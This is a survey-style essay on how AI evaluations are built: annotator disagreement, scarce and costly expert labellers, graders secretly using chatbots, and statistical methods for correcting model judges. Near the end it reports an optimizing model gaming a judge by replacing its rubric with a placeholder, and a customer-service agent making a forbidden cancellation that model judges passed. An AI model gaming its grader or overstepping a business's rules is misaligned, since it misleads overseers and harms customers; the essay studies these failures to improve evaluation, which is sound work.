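Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement, especially when even experts score below 80%. This requires several labels per case, and five may not be enough to sort the cases reliably by agreement. If 80% of all radiologists would give the same verdict on a case, a panel of five will still be unanimous about a third of the time. The unanimous cases are mostly the easy ones, and doctors may want a model's help most with the harder cases. For the harder cases, testers need better evidence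 than a vote, such as a biopsy or what later happened to the patient.

### Exam keys with more than one defensible answer

Medical exams contain some contested questions, even though they are supposed to avoid them. *From Small to Large* audited 612 medical exam keys. Of Claude Opus 5.5's 136 objections, 125 stood after the second review, and few of those concerned plain errors.

| Verdict on the key | All twelve models missed the question | Leading models disagreed | Total |
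|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Outdated | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Another answer equally defensible | 22 | 15 | 37 |
| Question ambiguous or flawed | 24 | 39 | 63 |
| Total | 65 | 60 | 125 |

Of the 125 objections, 100 were to questions with no single best answer as written, so changing the recorded answer wouldn't fix them. Some of these objections come from damaged text, such as misprinted options, and others from a difference of judgement. One question asks whether counting the small follicles in a patient's ovaries predicts the outcome of IVF better than age and a hormone test. The recorded answer is "maybe", but all twelve models answered "yes". The disagreement may be only about how strong a finding has to be before "maybe" becomes "yes".

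Removing all 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left their order almost unchanged. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had been tied with DeepSeek V4 Pro, moved slightly ahead.

Clinicians have not yet reviewed the objections, so these counts are one model's opinion of the answer keys. A model may call two answers equally defensible when any specialist would know which is right. An outside expert hired for the study, a veterinarian, checked only how another model had graded free-text answers.

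### More cases or more doctors per case

Two physicians per case, as in HealthBench, can show that physicians disagree but not how they are divided. The 22.5% disagreement rate could mean that about 13% of physicians dissent on every case, or that physicians are evenly divided on 45% of cases and unanimous on the rest. Telling these apart takes more physicians per case, which means fewer cases on a fixed budget. For example, 1,000 judgements can cover 1,000 cases once or 50 cases 20 times.

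Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied this choice by simulation. They used real sets of human labels, on subjects such as toxic comments and the safety of chatbot conversations, to build a simulator that generates new labels with a similar pattern of disagreement. It also generates answers from two models. Model A's answers follow the same distribution as the human labels, while model B's have noise mixed in, so A is better by construction. The researchers then varied the total number of labels from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, and recorded how reliably A came out ahead with each combination.

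*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a March 2026 summary for Google Research, says the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often take more than ten. About 1,000 labels in total can be enough if testers divide them between items and raters in a way that suits the measure. Adding items helps more than adding raters when the score is the share of items on which a model matches the majority vote, but adding raters is better when the score compares the model's answers with the full range of human opinion.

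In the chest-pain case, doctors are divided 60–40. One model reports that division, and another reports that all doctors favour the emergency department. Both get the majority verdict right, so majority scoring can't separate them. A measure called total variation adds up the differences between the model's percentages and the doctors', so 0 is a perfect match and 2 is the worst possible score. The table gives the average score for different numbers of doctors.

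| Doctors asked | Model that reports 60–40 | Model that reports 100–0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.80 |

When only one doctor judges each case, a model that reports complete agreement scores better than a more accurate one, because a single verdict always looks like complete agreement. Adding more cases with one doctor each would only make testers more certain of the wrong conclusion.

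None of the labels in the simulation came from medicine. Physicians cost far more than people who label comments, so ten per case may be unaffordable. The recommended numbers also depend on details of the simulation. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), a change in how the simulation resampled its data raised the number of labels needed on several measures from 500 to 2,500. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating per document produced more stable rankings of systems than two ratings on half as many documents. That result fits Korn and Welty's advice if the aim is to rank systems, but it doesn't help a tester who wants to know how opinion is divided.

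### One correct label or a range of judgements

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) describes a dispute about what labels are for, which underlies the budget question. One approach, dating from the 1970s, assumes that each item has one true label, which annotators report with some error. Statisticians estimate each annotator's error rate and use it to infer the true labels. The other approach treats the range of human judgements as the target, so averaging them loses information.

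The first approach suits questions of fact. If a patient has a pacemaker and two radiologists in five overlook it, a benchmark that preserves their verdicts preserves a mistake. Patients also need a single recommendation. If doctors split 60/40 between two pieces of advice, a model that advised identical patients in the same proportions would match the doctors' distribution, but patients wouldn't want to rely on it.

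The second approach is easier to defend than the first when no later fact could settle the matter. Whether mild chest pain justifies a trip to hospital depends partly on how one weighs a small risk of missing a heart attack against the burden of unnecessary visits. Borgohain and Mariathas point out that keeping all the labels lets testers distinguish a wrong answer from one that a minority of doctors would give. Testers should treat an answer that 40% of doctors would give differently from one that none would give.

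As the table above shows, a measure of the whole distribution of doctors' judgments can distinguish two models on a contested case if enough doctors have judged it. Elangovan and colleagues doubt that matching the range of opinion solves the problem, and suggest that no measure can tell experts from guessers on a contested dataset, but their derivation covers only scoring against a majority verdict.

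### Criteria that change during grading

Physicians can also disagree with their own earlier verdicts because reading more replies has changed what they look for. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of change in nine professionals who build products with language models. They used a tool that suggests grading criteria, asks the user to mark some outputs good or bad, and then picks the automatic checks that best match those marks. Participants needed criteria to start grading, but grading led them to revise those criteria, and some went back and changed earlier marks. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before seeing the outputs.

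A physician grading replies might start with the rule that a reply about a drug must mention its side effects. After reading a reply that lists forty of them, the physician may decide that replies should mention only the serious ones. The new rule is better, but the physician graded earlier replies by the old rule, and a second physician who never saw the long list may still be using the old rule.

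The study was small and its participants weren't doctors. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), which included both domain experts and lay users, also found that people refined and added criteria after reading outputs. It raises the question of how far such changes improve the criteria and how far people are just reacting to the outputs they saw. Criteria that reviewers write after reading one model's replies may fit that model's faults and overlook another's.

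A rubric fixed in advance keeps the standard constant, but it penalises only the faults its writers thought of. *When Rubrics Fail* tested medical rubrics on answers with planted errors and found that HealthBench's were less able to detect some kinds of error. Testers can instead revise the criteria as they go and regrade everything each time, but this takes much more grading. If reviewers grade 500 answers in five batches of 100, and after each batch revise their criteria and regrade every answer so far, they will make 2,000 judgements.

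## Who does the labelling: scarce speakers, costly experts and graders who use AI

Regrading answers on that scale requires enough qualified people, and it requires them to do the work themselves, but neither is certain in many languages and professions.

### Languages with few trained annotators

A language model can write as much Yoruba as anyone asks for, but the number of people able to judge it hardly changes from year to year. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026) reviews a decade of work on languages with little digital text and argues that this mismatch limits what anyone can know about progress in them. Automatic scores once served as a rough guide to quality, but judging a free-form answer takes someone who can tell whether it is fluent, true, safe and culturally appropriate, which requires more than being able to read the language.

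Marivate's figures show how few languages have any benchmark.

| Region | Languages | Covered by benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,144 | fewer than 80 |
| Southeast Asia | about 1,300 | 36 (SEACrowd) |
| South Asia | about 800 | 29 (IndicGenBench) |
| Americas, indigenous | over 1,000 | fewer than 25 |

GPT-4o averaged 59% on AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages. Current models would probably do better, but about two thousand other African languages have no score.

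These counts are only indirect evidence of a shortage of annotators, since a language may lack a benchmark because nobody paid for one. Marivate gives few headcounts but reports that early annotation teams sometimes had one person per language. With a single annotator, inter-rater agreement can't be measured, and a mistake stays in the answer key until another speaker happens to check it. Researchers later corrected FLORES, a widely used translation test, in four African languages.

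The workload is also hard to share, because a Yoruba speaker can't stand in for a Zulu speaker. In the earlier example, telling scores of 90% and 93% apart took 550 hours of annotators' time per model. If a language has five qualified evaluators and they grade ten new models a year, each will spend 1,100 hours grading, more than half a working year.

Testers can get more from scarce labels by choosing the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones, but they need a fair number of labels to find those questions. Volunteers can also help, as in the Aya project, which recruited people from over 100 countries to write training examples in 65 languages. But volunteers tire and drop out, and online campaigns tend to reach emigrants and well-connected speakers more than people living where the language is spoken.

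Many communities have also grown wary of this work. Marivate, who works in African language research, describes a history of research groups collecting languages like raw material, with speakers doing intensive annotation for little pay or credit and having no say over the resulting models. Communities now ask to own their data, decide who may use it and share in the benefits, and several new licences include such terms. Marivate also wants benchmark papers to state how many people annotated, who they were and what they earned. Negotiating all this slows evaluation further, but Marivate accepts the delay and would rather have one carefully checked dataset that meets a local need than millions of unverified words.

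### Experts for hire

Where experts are plentiful, AI companies can hire more of them. Early chatbots learned from thousands of general workers who wrote sample replies and rated answers, according to a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). The resulting models sounded clever but weren't reliable enough for much real work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can run code to check whether it works. There is no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies began paying professionals to write one. A former journalist, whom the article calls Katya, joined several hundred people who spent hours on each task, writing sample questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made those answers ideal.

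In October 2026 recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers up to $400 an hour, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Most work pays much less. On 5 December one job board put the median of 3,262 advertised rates at $50 an hour (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026). The same board's *The AI Training Rate Card* compares recruitment platforms' median advertised rates in each field.

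| Field | Best-paying platform | Worst-paying platform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 |
| Law | $141 | $20 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 |
| Software and IT | $110 | $30 |

Part of the gap in pay is because platforms hire in different countries. A benchmark's buyer would still want to know whether its "expert-written" answers came from the low or high end of the pay range. The 5,500 hours it took to tell a 90% model from a 91% one would cost $275,000 at the median rate of $50 an hour and $2.2 million at $400 an hour.

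Fewer experts are at work than the recruiters' publicity suggests. Foody (2026), chief executive of Mercor, which finds professionals for AI developers, claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that its network has more than five million experts. But Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform in a given week, as 凤凰网 reports. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿*, citing The Information. That is about $410 million over 26 weeks, or roughly $525 per active person per week. At $50 to $90 an hour, they average six to ten hours a week each, so the 30,000 do the work of perhaps 4,000 to 8,000 full-time employees.

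Many labellers are between jobs. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees working extra hours, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Working conditions can make it harder for even capable labellers to do the job well. The first project of one grader, Katya, stopped two days after she started. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the induction, and she graded conversations until she had to sleep. American data workers describe time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union.

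Most professional work still has no public test. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts 18,797 tasks in American occupations and finds that the 29 benchmarks in its index cover 924 of them, or 5%. Mercor has a commercial interest in finding gaps because it sells evaluations, and its index can make them look larger by leaving out private benchmarks and those that models have already mastered. Writing five questions for each of the other 17,873 tasks, at five hours of expert time per question and $90 an hour, would cost only about $40 million, a tenth of what Mercor paid its contractors in half a year. But many of the tasks are physical and would need a different kind of test. Five questions per task are also far too few for a precise score, and experts would have to replace them as models improved. Money would help less with the hardest material, such as the First Proof problems,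 which only a few specialists in each field can judge.

### Graders who use AI

Workers paid per item have a reason to let a chatbot do the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated how often this happened in the early months of ChatGPT. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, $1 to summarise a medical paper's abstract in about 100 words, and received 46 different summaries from 44 people.

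To tell whether a person or a model had written each new summary, the researchers trained a classifier on human-written summaries from an earlier study and ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts. It was 99% accurate on examples left out of its training. The classifier attributed 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) to a model, or 15 (33%) when the researchers counted only those with a classifier confidence of at least 98%. Keystroke logs showed that workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human-written. The sample is small, and summarising is unusually easy to hand to a model, so the rate for other tasks could be quite different.

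Later evidence suggests that the practice persisted. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written responses. Some of the others had probably missed them, and the figure doesn't measure how many workers use AI. The paper cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific admitted using language models to answer open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself, which was not prohibited.

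Some professional graders also use AI to do their work. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported on 22 September that several contractors had lost their jobs for it. OpenAI's contractors read ChatGPT conversations and rate or criticise the answers, among other tasks, and a single project can involve more than 10,000 of them. One contractor said people used AI "all the time". Cox doesn't say how many were dismissed, and interviews with a few contractors can't establish how common the practice is. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, said its contracts forbid using language models for the work and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

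OpenAI's projects have reviewers who check other contractors' work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and very fast work. Their instructions are to judge the overall pattern and not to tell contractors what aroused suspicion. The instructions prohibit AI detectors as unreliable, and the reviewers can't use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation.

Most of these clues are in the prose. A grader who only has to click "correct" or choose a score from 1 to 5 leaves no style to examine, and one who waits a few minutes before clicking won't look suspiciously fast. AI use is therefore hardest to detect in the short labels that many tests rely on. A ban on AI also doesn't guarantee careful labels. Another contractor told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

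### What copied labels do to a test

Suppose a company wants to know whether model A is a good judge of other systems' answers. A's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", is right for 85% of answers. Human graders working alone are right for 90%, and their mistakes are independent of A's. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 78%.

If the graders secretly copy A's verdict for 40% of the answers, they agree with A on all of those, and overall agreement rises to 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 100%, or about 87%. The table covers 1,000 answers and adds model B, which is as accurate as A but makes independent mistakes.

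| | Graders work alone | Graders copy A on 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels that are right | 90% | 88% |
| Agreement with model A | 78% | 87% |
| Agreement with model B | 78% | 77% |
| A's 150 wrong verdicts that the human label repeats | 15 | 69 |
| Agreement between two graders | 82% | 83% |

The labels have become only slightly less accurate, but A now looks ten points better than B. Nearly half of A's mistakes match the human label, so they look correct. The usual quality check, comparing two graders, shows almost nothing unusual because the graders usually copy on different answers.

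Real models share some mistakes, so B's agreement would probably fall less or even rise. The effect resembles anchoring on a suggested label, except that the tester doesn't know the grader saw a suggestion. If A is also the system under test, it is partly being graded against its own answers.

### A reference too long for a few experts to complete

Some projects openly use models to help build the reference, because people alone can't produce a complete one. Clinical trial protocols, which set out how a trial must run, can exceed 100 pages. Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, tested a system that extracts details such as doses, visit schedules and safety rules. To score it on 23 protocols, they needed a reference covering hundreds of items. They argue that a small group of experts can't guarantee a complete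 reference, because experts overlook things and get tired, and that adding enough reviewers would take too much labour.

Omissions from the reference distort scores. If a protocol names ten expected side effects and the reference lists only eight, a system that misses the same two gets full marks, and one that finds all ten may lose points for the extras. Babaeipour and colleagues instructed their model judge not to penalise additions that did not contradict the reference, but a system that repeats the reference's omissions would still get full marks.

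To build the reference, a human annotator extracted every item, and GPT-4o and Claude 3 did the same separately. GPT-5 then received the full protocol and the three versions in random order, with their sources hidden. It chose one or wrote a new answer, gave its reasons and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Two human experts divided the 40 answers with the lowest confidence ratings between them and upheld 35. Both also checked 24 other answers picked at random and upheld all of them.

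Babaeipour and colleagues estimate that the result is about as accurate as having two people annotate everything independently, but they didn't run that comparison. Even with 24 correct answers out of 24, the error rate could be as high as about 12% by the rule of three. The experts also saw GPT-5's answer when they judged it, so anchoring may have made them more likely to approve it.

### When AI help makes annotators better

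An annotator who consults a model may produce better labels, and on some tasks this is quite likely. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, found that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowdworkers at classifying tweets and news articles, at less than $0.003 per label. A crowdworker who copied its answers would therefore have improved the dataset.

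Babaeipour and colleagues tested AI assistance with 13 coordinators who run clinical trials. Each extracted information from two protocols, starting one with an empty spreadsheet and the other with a spreadsheet that the AI system had already filled in. The order and the protocols were random. With the filled-in spreadsheet, the median time the coordinators reported fell from 150 minutes to 90, and their average score rose from about 63 to about 73 out of 100.

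The improvement came mostly from information that is scattered through a protocol. For definitions and rules about adverse events, the score rose from 46 without help to 76 with it. For eligibility criteria, which protocols usually list in one place, the score was 94 with help and 97 without. Coordinators without help often left the adverse event fields blank, so the system was most useful for preventing omissions.

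The system alone would have scored about 70 on the same mix of items, so the coordinators' corrections added only about three points. The study may also overstate the benefit of assistance. GPT-4o supplied one of the three versions behind the reference and graded the coordinators' answers, while the assistance came from GPT-4o mini, a smaller model in the same family. Answers may have scored well partly because they matched that family's style. The researchers also work for the company that develops the system.

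The DeepFact specialists' improvement is better evidence that a model can help people label more accurately, because the correct labels for the hidden claims didn't depend on a model's output. But those specialists had first labelled every claim alone, and the model had to show its evidence.

None of these safeguards apply when a contractor secretly pastes a question into a chatbot. The label may well be right, but the tester will wrongly count it as independent of the model. Even when AI use is disclosed, someone must be able to reject a bad suggestion. This is especially difficult in the languages Marivate describes, where models have been trained on the least text and few speakers are available to correct them.

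## Replacing most human labels with a model judge

Testers can openly replace most human labels with a model judge's. The judge grades every output, people label a small random sample of the same outputs, and the tester uses that sample to correct the judge's bias. When contractors secretly paste their questions into a chatbot, a model's labels also replace human ones, but the tester can't account for it. According to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers now use judges' verdicts to compare models, train them and filter their training data.

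### Correcting the judge's pass rate

Suppose a judge passes 80% of a system's outputs. The system's accuracy may be higher or lower, because the judge fails some right outputs and passes some wrong ones. The judge's sensitivity is the share of right outputs that it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong outputs that it fails. If a share θ of the outputs is right, the judge's pass rate is

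p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

The first term covers the right outputs that the judge passes, and the second covers its false acceptances. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for θ:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a pass rate of 0.80, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, the corrected accuracy is 0.60 / 0.70, or about 86%. The pass rate was lower than the corrected accuracy because the judge wrongly failed 8.6% of all outputs and wrongly passed only 2.9%.

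Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language model judges and adds a confidence interval, because a tester has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from human labels.

The correction works badly with a poor judge. Its denominator is zero when the judge passes right and wrong outputs equally often, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the interval can widen sharply as the denominator approaches zero. If the sensitivity is 0.60 and the specificity 0.55, the denominator is 0.15, and a two-point error in the pass rate becomes a 13-point error in the corrected accuracy.

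Even a good judge can give unstable results when it is looking for something rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of papers from the Nature journals, used a model to judge whether points made by different reviewers were similar. Measured against human labels, the model was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs. If a judge with these error rates called 5% of pairs similar, the corrected rate would be 2.2%. With one fewer mistake on the 94 dissimilar pairs, the corrected rate would be 3.4%, and with one more it would be 0.9%, so a single human label can change the result by more than half.

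The study applied the same two error rates to all 65,704 pairs, including pairs with two human reviewers, although the labelled sample had no such pairs. The study describes this assumption as plausible but untested.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a more general method, which also works for scores from 1 to 5 and for many other quantities. To estimate an average, the tester takes the judge's mean over all the outputs and adds the mean gap between human and judge on the labelled ones:

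estimate = mean judge score on all outputs + mean (human score − judge score) on the labelled outputs.

Survey statisticians have long used this formula under the name "difference estimator". It needs no assumptions about how the judge works or how good it is. But the labelled outputs have to be a random sample of the outputs under test, and the tester must not have used them to build the judge.

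Suppose the judge from the first example grades 10,000 outputs and passes 80% of them, and people label 200 at random.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person passes** | 154 | 17 | 171 |
| **Person fails** | 6 | 23 | 29 |
| **Total** | 160 | 40 | 200 |

People passed 11 more of the 200 outputs than the judge did, a gap of 5.5 points, so the estimate is 80% + 5.5% = 85.5%. With n labelled outputs and N judged ones, its standard error is

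√(V(human − judge)/n + V(judge)/N),

where V is the variance per output. The second term almost vanishes when the judge grades thousands of outputs. The first depends on how erratic the gap between human and judge is, and only more human labels can reduce it.

In this example the standard error is 2.4 percentage points. The 200 human labels alone would have given 2.5, so having the judge grade 10,000 outputs barely helped. The judge's verdicts are informative, but using them at full weight also adds all the noise from its mistakes. A later version of the method, PPI++, therefore gives the judge a weight between 0, which ignores it, and 1, which is full weight. The best weight here is about 0.53, which lowers the standard error to 2.0.

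| Method | Estimated accuracy | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 80.0% | ±0.8 |
| 200 human labels alone | 85.5% | ±4.9 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 85.5% | ±6.4 |
| Prediction-powered, full weight | 85.5% | ±4.7 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 85.5% | ±3.9 |

Only the uncorrected pass rate is wrong, although it looks the most precise. The sensitivity and specificity correction has a wider margin than the human labels alone because it uses the labels only to estimate how often the judge errs, not to measure the system's accuracy directly. However, a tester can reuse those error rates for other models, whereas the prediction-powered method needs new labels for each one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that reuse assumes the judge errs equally often on every model's outputs. That assumption seems unsafe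 when one model's wrong answers are more convincing than another's, as Wen and colleagues found after RLHF.

With the best weight and an unlimited number of judged outputs, n human labels are worth as much as

n / (1 − r²)

labels without a judge, where r is the correlation between the human and judge scores. The judge can predict a share r² of the variation in human labels. The remaining share, 1 − r², is what people still have to measure. In the example, r is 0.61, so 200 labels do the work of about 320. A correlation of 0.7 makes each label worth about two, and 0.9 makes it worth about five.

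### Why the saving is often at most a factor of two

A correlation of 0.9 is hard to reach when the system under test is as good as the judge. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) assume that the share of outputs the judge grades correctly is at least one half but no higher than the model's own score. They prove that, under this assumption, no unbiased correction can make an estimate from a random sample of human labels more precise than one from twice as many human labels alone, however many outputs the judge grades.

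When a judge is right only as often as the model it grades, half of its rejections are mistaken. Suppose the model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge grades 900 of those 1,000 answers correctly and 100 incorrectly. If the judge catches 60 of the 100 wrong answers, it misses 40, so its other 60 mistakes must be right answers that it rejected. Half of its 120 rejections are therefore mistaken. The share is the same if it catches 80 wrong answers, because it must then have rejected 80 right ones. With a less accurate judge, more than half of the rejections are mistaken.

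When every verdict is pass or fail, r² is the product of two differences:

r² = [P(wrong | rejected) − P(wrong | passed)] × [P(rejected | wrong) − P(rejected | right)].

The first difference can't be more than one half, because at most half the rejected answers are wrong. The second can't be more than 1. So r² is at most one half, and 1 / (1 − r²) is at most 2. The judge that catches 60 wrong answers does considerably worse than that limit:

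r² = (60/120 − 40/880) × (60/100 − 60/900) ≈ 0.24.

Each human label is then worth about 1.3, even though the judge is right 90% of the time.

At best, a judge would save 275 of the 550 annotator hours needed per model to distinguish scores of 90% and 93%. The saving is useful, but it doesn't change the scale of the work. Earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues reviewed rarely found gains above 50%. In their own tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, judges that gave a plain verdict reduced the human labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when leading models of the time graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge express uncertainty helped a little. These judges are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models a tester uses.

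The limit doesn't apply if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. If it makes half as many, the maximum gain rises from two to four, and with a tenth as many it rises to 20. Having such a judge is realistic when a company tests a cheap model with an expensive one, or when judging is much easier than answering, perhaps because the judge can run code. It is least likely for a developer's newest model on hard questions. Including a reference answer in the judge's instructions may make judging easier, but someone has to write it.

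Dorner and colleagues point out that the limit also applies to crowdworkers whose majority verdict is less accurate than the model under test, so hiring cheaper people to do most of the grading wouldn't avoid the problem.

Skipping the human sample is riskier still. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, the judge's own answers serve as the answer key, and several newer models get everything right that the judge does, plus some more. Each extra right answer differs from the judge's and is marked wrong, so the best model comes last. Real models don't behave this neatly, but when Dorner and colleagues graded the ten leading models on MMLU using answers from Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79% of the questions, the ranking changed a great deal.

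A model judge that usually agrees with human labels can still rank models wrongly. If its verdicts are right 95% of the time, it can overstate one model's score by up to five percentage points and understate another's by the same amount. Without knowing more about the judge's mistakes, a tester can be sure which model is better only when their scores differ by more than ten points.

### Letting the judge choose what people label

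Dorner and colleagues' limit applies to labels for a random sample, so testers can sometimes do better by choosing which outputs people read. The log scanner in the earlier example would add almost nothing to a random sample, because only about one in 1,000 of the outputs it flagged was a real failure, which makes r² about 0.001. But using the scanner to select outputs for people to read cut their reading time to a hundredth.

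*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with the simpler of these two uses of a judge. The tester first uses the judge's scores to organise the sample that humans label, for instance by drawing some outputs from each range of scores. The tester should then add a statistical correction only if it improves the result enough to justify its full cost. This advice is based on particular sets of outputs and judges, and the paper calls for tests on new ones.

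Other recent methods handle judges that are more accurate on some outputs than on others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them differ between regions of the output. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) trains a classifier to predict where the judge will agree with people, and uses the judge only there. Its test case was human votes on which of two chatbot replies was better, and GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of them. That would correspond to a correlation of about 0.37 if wins and losses were evenly split. At that correlation, using the judge on every output would make each human label worth about 1.16 labels without a judge.

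Suppose the classifier can pick out half the comparisons, and the judge agrees with people on 80% of these. Using the judge only on that half makes each human label worth, on average, about 1.22 labels used without a judge. The gain from filtering is small because people still have to label the other half without the judge's help.

Testers can also use the labels they already have to decide what to label next. For example, once the order of two chatbots is clear, they can save effort by labelling comparisons between another pair that is still close. The usual formulas for confidence intervals don't hold in this case, because they assume that earlier results didn't influence the sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) provides intervals that stay valid when testers choose pairs of models this way.

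*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how many human labels a test needs to reach a given precision when a model judge assists. It accepts replacing human raters with a model judge in low-stakes settings where everyone knows what the score means. For safety and mental health, where the judgement is partly about values, it keeps expert ratings as the standard.

### How good judges are now

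All these savings depend on how good the judge is, and judges have improved quickly. Between January and April 2026, a project by Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott generated 1,000 economics papers on the effects of government policies, far too many for people to check, so they needed a model judge. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), they classified research errors in a scheme called CRED and built a benchmark that measures whether a model can find known errors of these kinds.

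About eighteen months before the paper's September 2026 version, the first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price for finding half of the errors also fell about 90-fold in a year.

The 99% is recall, the share of known errors that the model finds. A model could reach it by objecting to everything, so a reader also needs its precision, the share of its objections that are valid. The 99% has no matching precision figure because Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision for a different model, Codex 5.5 high, which had the best recall when they selected it.

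If a judge finds nearly every error, the human labour it can save depends on its precision, the share of the errors it flags that are real. In the formula for r², the first difference can't exceed the precision and the second can't exceed the recall, so r² is at most precision × recall. With 99% recall and 50% precision, each human label used with the judge is worth at most two used without it. With 90% precision the maximum is about nine, and with 99% it is about 50.

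The 99% also comes from papers with one known error each. Recall dropped when papers had several errors, as bad papers usually do. The models' stated confidence wasn't reliable enough to decide which papers could skip human review. CRED is still strong evidence that models can find specific, well-defined mistakes in long technical documents, where the DeepFact specialists missed many.

Model judges work less well when nobody has listed the possible errors in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running systems in which one model rewrites another's instructions to raise a judge's score or improve the judge's agreement with people. In an early prototype, a judge rated code quality from 1 to 5, and its ratings differed from human ratings by an average of 0.96 points. The optimizing model replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then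 wrote prose without any ratings, and the software silently recorded each missing rating as a 3. Since 3 was closer to the average human rating than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s, the average error fell to 0.92 and the system adopted the empty rubric.

Wahi concludes that a model judge's output should be advisory and that fixed mechanical checks should determine the final result. But the study's code benchmark depends on a model for most of its ground truth. Senior engineers rated 15 of the 54 code directories. Wahi then tuned a strong model until it came within 0.3 points of their ratings on average, and used it to label the other 39. Wahi admits that the paper argues against this arrangement, but says the alternative was to have no benchmark.

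That is a fair reason, but the 0.3 is probably too optimistic for the other 39 directories, because it comes from the 15 on which Wahi tuned the model. For the same reason, Angelopoulos and colleagues' method can't produce an unbiased correction from those 15 ratings. Engineers would have to rate a few more directories that Wahi didn't use for tuning. Even ten would give a rough idea of how far off the model's labels are.

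The weakest results are for agents that act on a user's behalf. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports on 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. In one, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The model judge passes the agent after reading the conversation, but the benchmark's own scoring fails it because the final database doesn't match the correct one.

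When the judge graded the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. Two people labelled 120 conversations and confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change to the database in 11 of them.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Model judge, with or without the airline's or shop's rules | 10 to 11 |
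| Stronger model judge | 6 |
| Stronger model judge with the rules | 0 |
| Simple check: was a change expected, and did one happen? | 0 |

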